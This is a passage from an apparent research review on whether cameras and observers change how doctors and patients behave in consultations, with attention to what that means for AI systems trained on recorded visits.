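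To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest effect they would count as negligible, then show that the whole range of effects compatible with their data lies below that limit. Campbell and colleagues came closer to doing this than most. A survey by other researchers had found that most patients would feel uncomfortable in a videotaped consultation, but none of the patients surveyed had ever been asked to take part in one. Campbell and colleagues reasoned that if filming made patients uncomfortable, they would be less satisfied afterwards.

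Eighteen general practitioners who train younger doctors each filmed one consulting session and left another unfilmed. Patients filled in an anonymous satisfaction questionnaire in the waiting room. The researchers calculated that 100 patients in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 5%. They collected 182 questionnaires from filmed patients and 197 from the others, enough by the same calculation to detect a difference of about 3.6%. They found no significant difference in overall satisfaction, in any part of the questionnaire or for any single doctor.

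This is decent evidence that filming does not lower average satisfaction much, but a minority of patients could still have minded a lot. If filming made one patient in ten 20% less satisfied and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 2%, and a study of this size would miss that more often than not.

Consent selection could also hide a small drop in satisfaction caused by filming. Eighteen patients (9%) refused filming, so the filmed group excluded them while the unfilmed group still included people who would have refused, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge. If such people were 10% less satisfied than everyone else, they would lower the unfilmed average by 0.9%, which would mask a drop of the same size among the filmed patients. That error is small and would become serious only with a much higher refusal rate.

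A more basic difficulty is that patients can be satisfied with a visit without having been candid. The man who told his doctor that he drank "now and then" may well have been satisfied with his, especially as the examination was so thorough.

Herzmark (1985) compared 295 filmed patients with 185 controls and found a difference at one practice. This might be due to chance or to how the staff there introduced the camera. If it was due to the staff, an average across practices would be the wrong measure.

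### A recent randomised trial

Few studies have randomly assigned patients to filmed or unfilmed visits. *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Sharing Video Recordings of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Bratches, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports one such study, at a rural clinic in the United States for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which patients gradually lose control of their muscles. These patients see up to a dozen specialists in one three- or four-hour visit and remember less than 40% of the advice. The researchers filmed the visits of 12 patients and gave them the recordings to watch at home. Another 12 patients had their usual visits, without filming.

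A week later, the filmed patients scored 7.64 on a satisfaction questionnaire and the unfilmed patients scored 6.70. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.92 points in favour of the unfilmed group to 2.86 in favour of the filmed group. The filmed group had been about one point more satisfied before the trial started, so the results show no sign that filming changed satisfaction. However, with only 11 people answering in one group and 9 in the other, the trial was very unlikely to show an effect.

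The trial also could not separate the effect of being filmed from the effect of having the recording afterwards. Being able to replay the neurologist's advice could make patients more satisfied, regardless of how filming affected the conversation. Bratches and colleagues wanted to learn whether patients and staff would accept recording, and the design was suitable for that.

The clinicians noticed no harm to the visits, but some felt more accountable and more aware of what they were doing when the camera was on. They thought this was good and that they should work the same way in unrecorded visits. If they did, the trial had the same spillover problem as the police trial in Washington.

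### Looking for an effect that fades

Researchers who have no unfilmed consultations sometimes compare early films with later ones. They reason that people get used to a camera, so behaviour that doesn't change between the early and later films was probably natural from the start.

Redman and colleagues used this approach within a project that videotaped more than 2,000 primary care consultations (*The assessment of reactivity in direct observation studies of doctor-patient interactions*, 1989). They measured how often doctors detected that a patient smoked (20 doctors, 619 consultations) or was psychiatrically disturbed (22 doctors, 564 consultations). These outcomes are much better than shares of time because they reflect whether the doctor found out something that mattered. After allowing for differences between doctors and in the mix of patients, they found no change in detection over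 successive sessions.

The lack of change across sessions is evidence against an effect that fades, at least over the filming period, but not against a constant one. If doctors detected half of all smokers on an ordinary day and 60% whenever a camera was present, detection would be 60% in every filmed session, and a graph of the results would be flat. Fear of disapproval, unlike novelty, might well have a constant effect of this kind.

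An effect could also fade too quickly for the method to detect. In one study in McCambridge and colleagues' review, the improvement under observation disappeared after ten to fifteen consultations. Redman and colleagues had about 30 consultations per doctor, so a similar change could be mostly over within the first session or two. They also asked 17 doctors and 279 patients about the filming. The patients reported no effect, but the doctors felt they had changed some of their behaviour. Doctors can be wrong about this, but a steady change in behaviour would fit both their answers and the flat results.

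A much larger study did find a change over time, but it used a human observer instead of a camera. *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients* (Goodwin, Stange and colleagues, 2017) covers 4,454 visits to 138 family doctors in Ohio. A research nurse sat in the least obtrusive corner of the room on two days about four months apart and noted what was happening in every 15-second interval.

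| Time per visit (minutes) | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Whole visit | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Taking the history | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Planning treatment | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Physical examination | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Structuring the visit | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Health education | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Answering questions | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The activities overlap, so they add up to more than the whole visit. Only the first five of the seven differences are statistically significant. Goodwin and colleagues think that the doctors were trying to be more thorough in front of an observer and had relaxed by the second day. This seems right to me, though the doctors could also just have been busier on the second day.

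If they are right, the extra minute is a minimum estimate of the effect, because it measures only the part that had faded by the second day. Any effect that remained that day is included in the baseline.

### What the notes missed

Goodwin and colleagues also compared the notes from 242 patients' observed visits with the notes from each patient's previous, unobserved visit. Eight items, including prescriptions, referrals, the extent of the examination and the number of screening tests, did not differ significantly. The researchers took this to indicate "no effect" of the observer on what doctors documented.

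The prescribing figures show why that is too strong. Doctors prescribed a drug at 63.4% of the observed visits and 60.0% of the previous ones, with a p-value of 0.46. This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 6 percentage points lower under observation to about 12 points higher. The data therefore do not exclude a 12-point rise in prescribing, which would be important to anybody training a system on these visits.

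Notes are also a poor way to compare consultations with and without a camera, because they can list examinations that never happened. If a doctor's template lists the same examination whatever she does, her notes will be the same whether or not she does it properly.

Other researchers have found differences when they looked at what doctors noticed or decided. *Presence of observers at patient-practitioner interactions* (Starfield, Steinwachs and colleagues, 1979) examined follow-up visits in an urban practice. With a neutral observer in the room, practitioners recognised more of the problems from patients' previous visits, but the improvement was limited to problems that the patients themselves had said needed follow-up. The practitioners may have listened more carefully, or the patients may have been more willing to bring the problem up again. A tool like TIMER would have had trouble detecting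 either change.

The ten paediatricians who prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics under observation are another example. The doctors at one of the two practices also diagnosed bacterial illness less often in observed visits, by 29 percentage points. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the researchers took diagnoses from the doctors' questionnaires for observed visits and from medical records for the others. Still, ten doctors are not many more than four, and the difference was large enough to detect. The choice of outcome probably affects whether a study detects a difference at least as much as the number of doctors does.

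### Patients who felt the observer's presence

When asked how much the nurse had changed what they said or did, 74% of the 3,062 Ohio patients who answered chose "not at all", and about 9% chose "quite a bit" or "a lot". Among the doctors, 55% chose "not at all" and nobody chose "a lot". The nurses thought they had affected 17% of the doctors, a smaller share than the doctors themselves reported.

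The odds of reporting an effect were 61% higher among non-white patients and 31% lower among those educated beyond high school. Patients in poorer health also reported one more often. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that these patients may have mistrusted medical research, or that the observers, who were mostly white and healthy, may have seemed very different from them. Nearly a third of the patients did not answer the question, and those who did were more often white, so the 74% may be a little too high.

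Doctors' reports of being affected by the camera were not associated with their patients' reports. A doctor's sense that the day went normally is therefore weak evidence that her patients felt free to talk.

Researchers sometimes omit these details when they cite such work. *What makes a good general practice consultation?*, an interview study that used filmed consultations, cites as reassurance a US primary care study that found little effect from an in-person observer. But the interview study's participants had low socioeconomic status and chronic illnesses, so they resembled the Ohio patients most likely to report an effect.

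It is also unclear how far results about a nurse apply to a camera. Asan and Montague (2014), in *Using video-based observation research methods in primary care health encounters*, state that cameras influence people "far less than a human observer", and Herath and colleagues likewise consider studies with a visible investigator to be at greater risk. This is plausible for self-consciousness, since a camera has no facial expression. But many people can watch a recording over many years, whereas a nurse leaves only with her notes, and Asan and Montague give this as a reason some people may be less willing to accept a camera than a live observer. Pringle, Robins and Brown compared the two in 1984, with a second doctor as the observer, but they looked at patients' stress, which does not by itself show whether patients left things out.

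Goodwin and colleagues had also tried to keep the effect small by telling nobody their hypotheses, asking everyone to ignore the nurse and observing consecutive visits so that the routine stayed normal. They limit their conclusion to studies that take such precautions.

### How large an effect the studies could have missed

A study might compare n filmed visits with n unfilmed ones on something that doctors do in about half of their visits, such as asking about alcohol. The smallest difference it would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about 2/√n. This is 20 percentage points with 100 visits in each group and 10 points with 400.

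The formula can be rearranged to give the number of visits a study needs. The odds ratios below are three of the averages from the two reviews of the Hawthorne effect.

| Odds ratio | 50% would become | Visits needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 53.9% | about 2,600 |
| 1.41 | 58.5% | about 550 |
| 1.80 | 64.3% | about 200 |

Campbell and colleagues had about 190 patients in each group, and Herzmark's groups were equivalent to about 230 each. If they had measured a yes-or-no behaviour of this kind, they could reliably have detected a change of 13 to 15 percentage points, but would probably have missed a much smaller one.

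The calculation treats every visit as independent, so it overstates the precision of a study with few doctors. Doctors differ in how they react to a camera, and researchers can't learn how a fifth doctor would react by filming the same four for longer. If filming makes doctors ask about alcohol more often, and the increase varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over four doctors has a standard error of 5 points (10/√4). The 95% interval then extends 3.18 standard errors, or about 16 points, in each direction. An average increase of 15 points would not be statistically significant, even if the researchers had measured each doctor perfectly. With 138 doctors, as in Ohio, the interval would extend less than 2 points in each direction.

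A camera's effect on rare events is even harder to detect. Suppose that 4% of patients tell their doctor that they drink heavily when nobody is filming, and that a camera halves this to 2%. A study would need about 1,160 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With groups the size of those in Campbell and colleagues' study, about eight unfilmed patients and four filmed ones would mention heavy drinking, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

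## What recordings and participants show about awareness of the camera

Few studies have compared filmed and unfilmed visits, and most are small, so researchers have also searched recordings for signs that people reacted to the camera and asked participants whether it made a difference. Both kinds of evidence suggest that most people soon pay little attention to the camera, but they can't show how often patients leave something out because of it, which probably matters more to an AI developer.

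### Counting glances at the camera

Researchers usually measure awareness of the camera by having coders watch the recordings and mark every visible reaction to it, such as a look at the lens or a remark about being filmed. Researchers who filmed 45 patients with 14 cancer doctors looked for six such behaviours. Eleven patients showed none of them. Among the rest, the behaviours took up about 0.1% of the visit on average, which is between one and seven seconds for visits that lasted from about a quarter of an hour to almost two hours. Seven of the 14 doctors reacted visibly. Most reactions came very early in the visit or while the doctor was out of the room, and the researchers concluded that video can be a non-reactive way to study medical visits.

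*Audio-video recording of health care encounters for pediatric chronic conditions* (2015) applies a similar method to 155 visits by children with one of five chronic conditions. Coders marked 634 signs that someone was aware of the camera, or about four per visit. These signs were 0.59% of everything coded, but the percentage is low partly because the coders marked nearly 700 events per visit.

The researchers also found that visits with more of these signs of awareness differed negligibly in how people communicated and how they rated the visit afterwards. This comparison is more informative than the count because it concerns the consequences of awareness. But it relies on glances to identify the people the camera affected. If a camera makes everyone slightly more careful, including people who never look at it, visits with many glances will resemble visits with few.

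Younger children showed awareness of the camera more often than older ones. They may have been more curious, but they had also had less practice at hiding their awareness. An adult who knows it is odd to stare at a camera could be just as aware of it as a small child who waves.

### What coders cannot count

A coder can mark when a patient looks at the lens, but not when a patient silently decides not to mention their drinking.

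*Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* (Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filmed consultation with a man who had advanced cancer. When the doctor briefly left, the man and his wife began a quiet, private conversation. It ended when she looked towards the camera and made a hushing sign. A coder would record one event lasting a second or two, but the more important effect is the loss of whatever the couple would have said next, which the film cannot show. It may have been trivial, or a worry they would have agreed to raise when the doctor came back. Karlsen and colleagues point out that the interruption could have affected his care.

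The doctor's absence probably helps explain this, since the cancer patients in the earlier study also reacted most when they had little else to attend to. Patients who rarely glance at the camera while the doctor is talking may therefore have forgotten it, or they may just be busy. A patient can look at the doctor while answering a question about alcohol and still be very aware of the camera.

The omission was also visible only because the wife had to signal to her husband. A patient who comes alone can just stop talking. *Testing the acceptability and feasibility of video observational methodology* describes a similar case from filmed workshops for parents and adolescents. One mother said her child kept telling her not to say some things because "they can hear everything that we are saying".

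Counting reactions to the camera can also exaggerate its effect on behavior. Karlsen and colleagues describe an intensive care patient on a ventilator who could not speak. When a nurse missed his attempts to communicate, he looked into the camera and shook his head. He was plainly reacting to the camera, but his frustration was presumably real, and the nurse would have missed the same signals if no camera had been there.

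Asking patients beforehand what they plan to bring up is a more promising way to detect omissions. Researchers at Keele University asked 190 patients aged 49 to 93 and then filmed their visits to the family doctor, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *Patients aren’t disclosing their symptoms*. Most patients intended to discuss at least one symptom. In 43 of the consultations, patients left out a total of 67 symptoms they had planned to discuss, and tiredness was among the most common.

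Nobody can tell how many of those 67 symptoms patients left out because of the camera, since there was no unfilmed group and patients also run out of time or lose their nerve in ordinary visits. Researchers could find out by giving patients the same questionnaire before filmed and unfilmed visits, then asking them afterwards which symptoms they had mentioned. With 190 patients in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 23% of visits to about 36%, and detecting a smaller rise would require more patients.

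### What participants report

A January 2026 review by Herath and colleagues combined what participants in camera studies said about their own reactions. It covers 28 studies with 2,586 participants, inside and outside medicine. Three survey questions appeared often enough to average the answers.

| What participants reported | Average | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the camera | 48% | 22–75% | 99% |
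| Having concerns about it | 19% | 6–32% | 98% |
| Changing their behaviour because of it | 15% | 8–23% | 96% |

The I² values are near their maximum, so the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. The interval of 8 to 23% describes uncertainty about the average, and individual clinics may fall outside it. The average comes from nine studies, and the width of the interval implies that their results had a standard deviation of roughly 11 percentage points. A tenth study could therefore plausibly find anything from 0 to about 40%.

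The studies also differed greatly. Herath and colleagues attribute the variation partly to extreme outliers and cite nine studies, apparently the nine they pooled. The people studied include family doctors' patients, doctors at a Nigerian hospital and people whose blinks researchers were counting, so it is hard to say whom an average describes.

The underlying studies were also weak, scoring between one and six stars out of nine for freedom from bias. Herath and colleagues requested missing data for 24 studies and received four replies, none with data they could add. They ran their search on 1 December 2022, more than three years before the review came out, so the review leaves out newer research.

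Only two of the studies reported both how many people noticed the camera and how many changed their behaviour. In Herzmark's study of general practice patients, 80% of those who noticed the camera said they had behaved differently. In the study of children with chronic conditions, which relied on coded behaviour, the figure was 9.8%. Such a large gap is probably due more to differences in what the researchers counted as a change than to differences between the patients.

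Herath and colleagues call 15% a small proportion and recommend that researchers keep using cameras, with care. Whether that is small depends on what the recordings are for. A slight change in 15% of patients would hardly affect the average length of a visit. But in the earlier example, where 4% of patients mention heavy drinking, the recordings would miss half of those conversations if two patients in every hundred kept quiet about it. The 15% figure also does not show what people changed, or by how much.

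### Studies with objective measures

Herath and colleagues count six studies in the review that measured behaviour directly, though they describe seven. Two measured hand hygiene, and their results conflict. People appeared to react to the camera in two others, one of how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) and one of how quickly people completed a search task. The remaining three found no apparent reaction in errors when putting on protective equipment, in blinking, or in the coded visits of the children with chronic conditions.

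This roughly fits the idea that observation changes people's choices more than behavior that depends on skill. With so few studies, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Herath and colleagues list the blinking study among those in which people did not react to the camera, but its title includes the words "Awareness that one's blinks are being counted alters blink behavior". Both could be right if people ignored the camera until they learned what it was measuring. Herath and colleagues argue that reactivity is greatest when participants know what the researchers are looking for. A doctor who knows that an AI system will grade her eye contact may therefore react more than one who knows only that the camera is on.

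### Cameras compared with human observers

Herath and colleagues also suggest that cameras cause much less reactivity than human observers do. They compare their 15% with the 42.2% of people who changed their behaviour in front of an observer. The difference is 27 percentage points, or a reduction of nearly two-thirds, although they describe it as a reduction of 27%. They advise caution because the 42.2% does not come from a meta-analysis.

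A bigger problem with the comparison is that the figure for human observers is based on objective criteria such as hand hygiene, and the figure for cameras mostly on what people said about themselves. Somebody may wash their hands more often in front of an observer without realising it, or without admitting it later. Part of the 27 points could come from this difference in method.

A fairer test would use self-reports for both the observer and the camera. In the Ohio study by Goodwin and colleagues, 26% of patients and 45% of doctors reported that the research nurse had affected them at least a little. Using that figure for patients shrinks the gap between observer and camera from 27 percentage points to 11. Some of the remaining gap may come from the wording, because the Ohio patients could report a slight effect, and most who reported any effect chose that answer. Patients who have to answer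 yes or no might well call a slight effect no effect. Another camera study might also find a figure as high as 26%.

Cameras may still be less intrusive than observers. A small device on a shelf is easier to ignore than a stranger in the corner. All four studies in the review that reported using a camera under 10 centimetres found no influence on behaviour, comfort or performance. But the published figures don't show how large the advantage is, and for doctors they include no separate average for cameras to compare with the 45%.

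### What clinicians and students say

Interviews show more clearly what people mean when they say a camera did or did not affect them. For *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors’ clinical and interpersonal skills* (2021), Aujla, Ilori and colleagues filmed 142 consultations at a hospital outpatient clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, and then interviewed all nine doctors for about ten minutes each. Six of the nine had never been on camera with patients before. About a third said it felt unnatural at first but they soon consulted as usual. Four said they had ignored the camera from the start, two said they forgot about it, and one said it may have encouraged them to perform better.

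Four doctors said they had ignored the camera, but the doctors' suggestions for improving the study make it seem harder to ignore. Five doctors wanted it in a less conspicuous place so that it would distract doctors and patients less. One of the four also complained that its position was too obvious, so a doctor can evidently ignore a camera while still being aware of it.

Aujla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the size of any effect of the camera. They could not use their quality scores for this, because the typical consultation scored 100% on the checklist. They suggest that the care was good or that the raters were generous. The doctors could also have been on their best behaviour, but the checklist cannot measure improvement above 100%.

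All 14 regular staff at the ALS clinic in the United States answered a short survey when the trial ended. Some felt more accountable on camera, but Bratches and colleagues do not report how many. They also asked eight pairs of patients and caregivers for an interview, and six pairs responded, four of them in writing. None reported that recording had harmed a visit, and one caregiver thought that neither they nor the patient had paid much attention to it.

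Yet recording did change what some of these patients did. One no longer had to take notes, which had been a distraction, because the video would be available later. Another, whose caregiver could not come to a short-notice appointment, went alone because the caregiver could watch the recording. Both changes helped the patients, so people asked about harm would have no reason to mention them. But a developer who treated these visits as typical would see less note-taking and fewer companions than in usual care.

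Groener, Bugaj and colleagues (2015), in *Video-based on-ward supervision for final year medical students*, filmed nine students at a hospital in Heidelberg while they took histories from real patients or carried out procedures on them. They report in the abstract that filming did not influence behaviour, but in interviews students described working more diligently and asking for more details than usual. During a physical examination, one student made extra comments "for the camera" that were of no interest to the patient. The supervisor had told the students not to explain their actions aloud except as part of talking to the patient.

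Other students talked less, keeping to what they thought was important. If some people talk more on camera and others talk less, the average amount of talk may not change. A comparison of filmed and unfilmed visits would then show no difference, even though an AI trained on the films would be learning from two unusual styles.

Students are not typical clinicians, and the camera was not the only thing affecting them. The supervising doctor stood in the room, operated the camera and gave feedback afterwards. The students thought supervision might have changed their behaviour even without filming. But all nine had been filmed before in communication classes, so the novelty of filming is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

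### Can people report their own reactivity?

People can accurately report how a camera changed their behavior only if they know how they would have behaved without it. A doctor who has done thousands of ordinary visits can at least compare the recorded one with those, but a patient seeing a specialist for the first time has no such comparison and may blame nerves for behavior that was partly due to the camera.

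People also miss things about themselves that others can see. On a questionnaire, nearly all of the eight patients in Heidelberg gave the lowest possible rating to the statement that filming had falsified the situation. But one student remembered being distracted because the patient kept looking into the camera instead of talking to her. That patient may have given a higher rating than the others, or may not have realised how often they looked at the camera.

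Even people who know that they held something back may not say so. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites a survey in which more than 95% of filmed patients indicated that they had not felt uneasy or withheld anything from their doctor for fear of the camera. This is reassuring about most patients, but those who did conceal something from their doctor are the least likely to answer truthfully, because they would have to admit it to researchers. Where patients answer may matter too. In *The reactions of patients to a video camera in the consulting room*, Martin and Martin found that patients expressed more reservations in a questionnaire at home than at the surgery.

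People who felt self-conscious may also assume that they behaved differently when they did not. The doctors in *The assessment of reactivity in direct observation studies of doctor-patient interactions* who felt that filming had changed their behaviour may have been right, or they may have made this mistake. The share of people whom a camera affects could therefore be higher or lower than the average of 15%.

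Researchers could get better answers by playing the recording back to participants. Karlsen and colleagues showed some intensive care patients parts of their films, mainly to help them remember a period when they had been very ill. An interviewer could also stop the recording at a pause and ask what the patient had been about to say. This should help with reactions people have forgotten, though not with anything they still want to hide. Watching the recording can also be unpleasant. Children who watched themselves learning to have injections months earlier were embarrassed to see how frightened they had been.

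### What the reports suggest about habituation

Reports that people get used to the camera are common and fairly consistent. Herath and colleagues found six publications that linked more time on camera to more comfort and less reactivity, all based on surveys or individual comments. In the filmed workshops for parents and adolescents, nine parents said they had been nervous at the first session, and participants generally felt more natural by the third. The children, parents and nurses in the injection study told the researcher they had quickly forgotten the cameras, although she was in the room with them.

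Coders saw the cancer patients react to the camera mostly at the start of their visits. In the study of children with chronic conditions, they saw fewer signs that clinicians were aware of the camera as the clinicians took part in more filmed visits, although this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). Together with the interviews, these findings make it quite likely that most people stop noticing the equipment.

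It is much less clear whether they also become more candid. Some workshop participants said they were aware of the recording throughout and held back negative behaviour, and one of the five pairs Semeniuk and Riesch interviewed said the same. The child who warned her mother was worried about who could hear them, and getting used to the equipment would not change who could hear. Fewer glances at the camera are also weak evidence that doctors' care has returned to normal, which researchers can establish only by measuring the care itself.

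Some reminders of the camera are avoidable. In Ibadan, a technician started and stopped the recording by hand for each patient, and two of the nine doctors found this distracting. Equipment that runs all day would avoid this. Two doctors also suggested asking for consent on a different day, so that the conversation about filming would not be fresh in people's minds during the visit. That might well reduce reactivity, but patients who forget about the camera won't think to ask someone to turn it off.

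Discarding the first recordings is harder with patients than with clinicians. Karlsen and colleagues mention a research team that made five videos of each patient and never used the first. A developer who did the same with clinic visits would have no usable recordings of patients who came only once.

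## Clinical performance measured with and without a known observer

Clinicians who know that someone is watching often do more of what they know they should do, and they usually return to normal soon after the observer leaves. The best evidence comes from studies with a second, less visible measure of the same work, such as a soap dispenser counter that keeps recording after the observer has left. These studies come closer to measuring usual care than films or questionnaires can. But nearly all of them tested human observers, so they are a better guide to which behaviours change than to how much a camera would change them.

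### Counting hand hygiene with and without an auditor

Hospital staff are supposed to wash their hands or rub them with alcohol at set moments, such as before touching a patient. Many hospitals send an auditor to the ward to record how often staff do so. Staff can see the auditor, so the recorded rate may be higher than the usual rate.

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used electronic dispensers to measure how much hand hygiene improves when an auditor is present. On two transplant wards in Canada, each press of a dispenser's lever sent a time-stamped signal to a database. The auditors wore electronic tags, so the team could work out which dispensers an auditor could see at any moment. Staff knew that the system was recording the dispensers, but neither they nor the auditors knew the research question.

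| Hallway dispensers | Presses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In view of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of view, at the same time | 1.48 |
| Same place, 1–5 minutes before the auditor came | 1.50 |
| Same place, 1–3 weeks earlier | 1.07 |

Each comparison addresses a different objection. If the ward had just been busier during the audits, staff would also have used the other dispensers more. If auditors had been drawn to places where people were already cleaning their hands, the rate would have been high before they arrived.

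The hospital's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), mentions that auditors typically stayed out of patients' rooms, and the threefold increase applies only to the hallways. A nurse who normally cleans her hands inside the room might do it in the hallway when an auditor is there, which would add a dispenser press to the hallway count without improving her hand hygiene.

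A count of presses also doesn't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands. Researchers at an intensive care unit in São Paulo used infrared sensors to detect both these occasions and hand cleaning (*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*). The sensors recorded hand hygiene on 70.6% of occasions with a human observer present and 40.3% without one. Similar equipment produced both numbers, so the 30-point gap is more convincing than a comparison between a person's count and a machine's. However, the unobserved figure covers day and night, while the observers may have come mostly during the day.

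In *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (2015), intensive care staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour during two-hour audits and 8 times an hour during the rest of the same shifts. Some of this difference could be due to auditors visiting at busy times of day.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, avoided this problem by comparing the same hours on different days. A student openly observed two rooms of a German intensive care unit on ten mornings, while Wi-Fi dispensers counted presses there and in the rooms next door. With the student watching, staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions when they should have. The team found that staff pressed the dispensers 24% less often without an observer, and so estimated that the unobserved figure was about 53%. But the reported averages fell by a third, from 3.9 presses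 per patient per hour with the student to 2.6 without, which would put the unobserved figure nearer 47%.

The rate next door was in between, at 3.1 presses. This may be the same kind of spillover that researchers suspected in the Washington police trial, although the difference from unobserved days could be due to chance.

Measured performance also depends on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist at the same hospital had recorded rates of 80 to 85% in this unit over the years, compared with the 70% the student recorded. This fits the suspicion that doctors will be more guarded on camera if managers might watch the recordings.

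### Why the estimates differ so much

Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies that compared routine audits with another measure taken over the same period. They used "Hawthorne effect" to mean only reactivity. Estimates of the effect ranged from −6.9 to 65.3 percentage points. The negative estimate, which would mean that staff did worse in front of an auditor, came from few observations.

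Some of this variation is probably real. The effect was 4.2 points in one study of intensive care and 16.4 points in transplant units, and was largest in studies of a whole hospital or several general hospitals. Purssell and colleagues suggest that staff who treat very vulnerable patients already clean their hands more carefully, so they have less room to improve. They also suspect that managers may have sent researchers to wards where practice was already good.

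Poor measurement probably explains some of it too. None of the nine studies fully described how the researchers checked their second measure. In one, the covert auditors had one day of training and one of supervised practice, and the researchers admitted that staff might have recognised them. If staff recognise a covert auditor, the study compares two kinds of observed behaviour and will underestimate the effect.

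*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that, in studies comparing open with covert observers, the gap in hand hygiene was 7 to 16 percentage points before 2009 and 30 to 34 points afterwards. That year the World Health Organization's "Five Moments", a list of when to clean one's hands, became the standard. Staff may find it easier to do well when they know exactly what an auditor is counting, though the studies also took place in different hospitals, which could explain some of the change. This would be a concern for recordings meant to train a system that grades clinicians, because a published scoring guide would show them what to do on camera.

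### Doctors in Tanzania

*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) is the best-known study of how an observer affects the way clinicians examine patients. It found an improvement of 13 percentage points, which disappeared after ten to fifteen consultations. McCambridge and colleagues include the study in their review.

A doctor from the research team sat in on consultations at clinics in the Arusha region. To find out what happened before the observer arrived, the researchers asked patients leaving the clinic whether the clinician had taken each step that national guidelines required for their illness, such as asking how long it had lasted or listening to the chest. According to patients' answers, quality was steady before the observer arrived, jumped when the observer sat down, and then steadily declined.

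Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, also interviewed patients whose clinicians worked at the same clinics but had no observer, and found no significant change in the care those patients received. So the observed clinicians seem to have reacted to the doctor observing in their own room, and not just to a research team in the building.

However, this part of the work followed only 12 observed clinicians, with an average of about 6 interviewed patients each before the observer arrived and 11 afterwards. The average clinician therefore had hardly any interviewed patients in the range where quality returned to normal, and the exact number of consultations is uncertain. Many of the clinicians were clinical officers with two or three years of medical training, not physicians in the usual sense.

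A larger dataset covers 80 clinicians and about 1,100 observed consultations, but no unobserved ones. On average, clinicians did about half of what the guidelines required, and about 10 percentage points more when the observer first arrived. Leonard and Masatu interpret the early consultations as the clinicians' best work and the later ones as their normal practice. Being observed does not increase medical knowledge, so the difference, which researchers call the "know-do gap", must come from effort.

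The gap was largest in government clinics. Clinicians who worked for churches, charities or private owners changed much less on average. Leonard and Masatu think this is because many of these clinicians had managers who could hire and fire, so they were already working closer to their best. If Leonard and Masatu are right, a camera should change care least where doctors already expect someone to check their work. The recordings would then overstate quality most in the worst clinics and make clinics look more alike than they are.

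Physical examination changed more than the questions clinicians asked. In government-style clinics, where managers had little local authority, the paper reports a fall in examination of about 20 percentage points over ten consultations. This is probably too high, because the figure seems to be a coefficient from a probit model, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes, reported as a change in percentage points. The same coefficient corresponds to a fall of at most 8 points. In separate tests with acted cases, clinicians who did more of the required examination were more likely to reach the right diagnosis, whereas asking more questions made little difference. Questions would matter more for a patient who drinks heavily.

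Clinicians in most of the organisations ordered more laboratory tests when the observer first arrived, but those in one organisation ordered significantly fewer. The observers had been worried that this organisation ordered tests that the patients' symptoms did not call for. A manager there later explained that it had asked staff to test more to find undetected illnesses, and agreed that the policy needed another look. The clinicians seem to have moved towards what they thought another doctor would approve of, which in this case meant ordering fewer tests. A developer therefore can't assume that filmed visits always contain too much testing or treatment.

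### Testing the exit interview itself

Interviewing patients as they leave only works as a hidden measure if the interviews don't change how clinicians behave. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, tested this during a trial of training in malaria care in Tanzania. An interviewer visited each clinic on two randomly varied days a week and told the staff about the visit. The researchers used clinic registers to compare those days with the others, across 18 clinics and 19,579 consultations.

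| What staff wrote in the register | No interviews | Interviews | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malaria test result | 18.4% | 20.6% | 1.11 (0.98–1.26) |
| A malaria drug despite a negative test | 9.8% | 8.4% | 0.83 (0.56–1.23) |
| A malaria drug without a test result | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.73 (0.53–1.00) |

All three differences point toward better care, but none is statistically significant. The changes in percentage points are small, partly because staff were already following the prescribing advice in most cases. For example, only 2.6% of untested patients got a drug they shouldn't have, which left little room for improvement.

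The registers are also a weak measure because staff filled them in themselves. Staff recorded about two more consultations a day when an interviewer was there, and they may have written down more test results without doing more tests. They also knew that researchers regularly photographed the registers. This gave them some reason to be careful even on days without an interviewer, which would hide part of any effect.

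The observer in Leonard and Masatu's Arusha study was a fellow doctor in the consulting room, while the observer in the malaria trial was a local person with two days of training who sat outside. This difference may help explain why the doctor had more influence. The trial also gives some support to using exit interviews to measure care, because they seem to change it only modestly, if at all.

*Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* used registers in a similar way to study health workers in rural Ethiopia. According to the registers, the workers correctly managed the main illnesses for 66% of children seen in front of the survey team and 68% of children seen before it arrived. These figures show no sign of an observer effect, though again the workers had written the records. For pneumonia alone, the result was compatible with care being anywhere from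 22 percentage points worse to 10 points better under observation.

### Unannounced standardised patients

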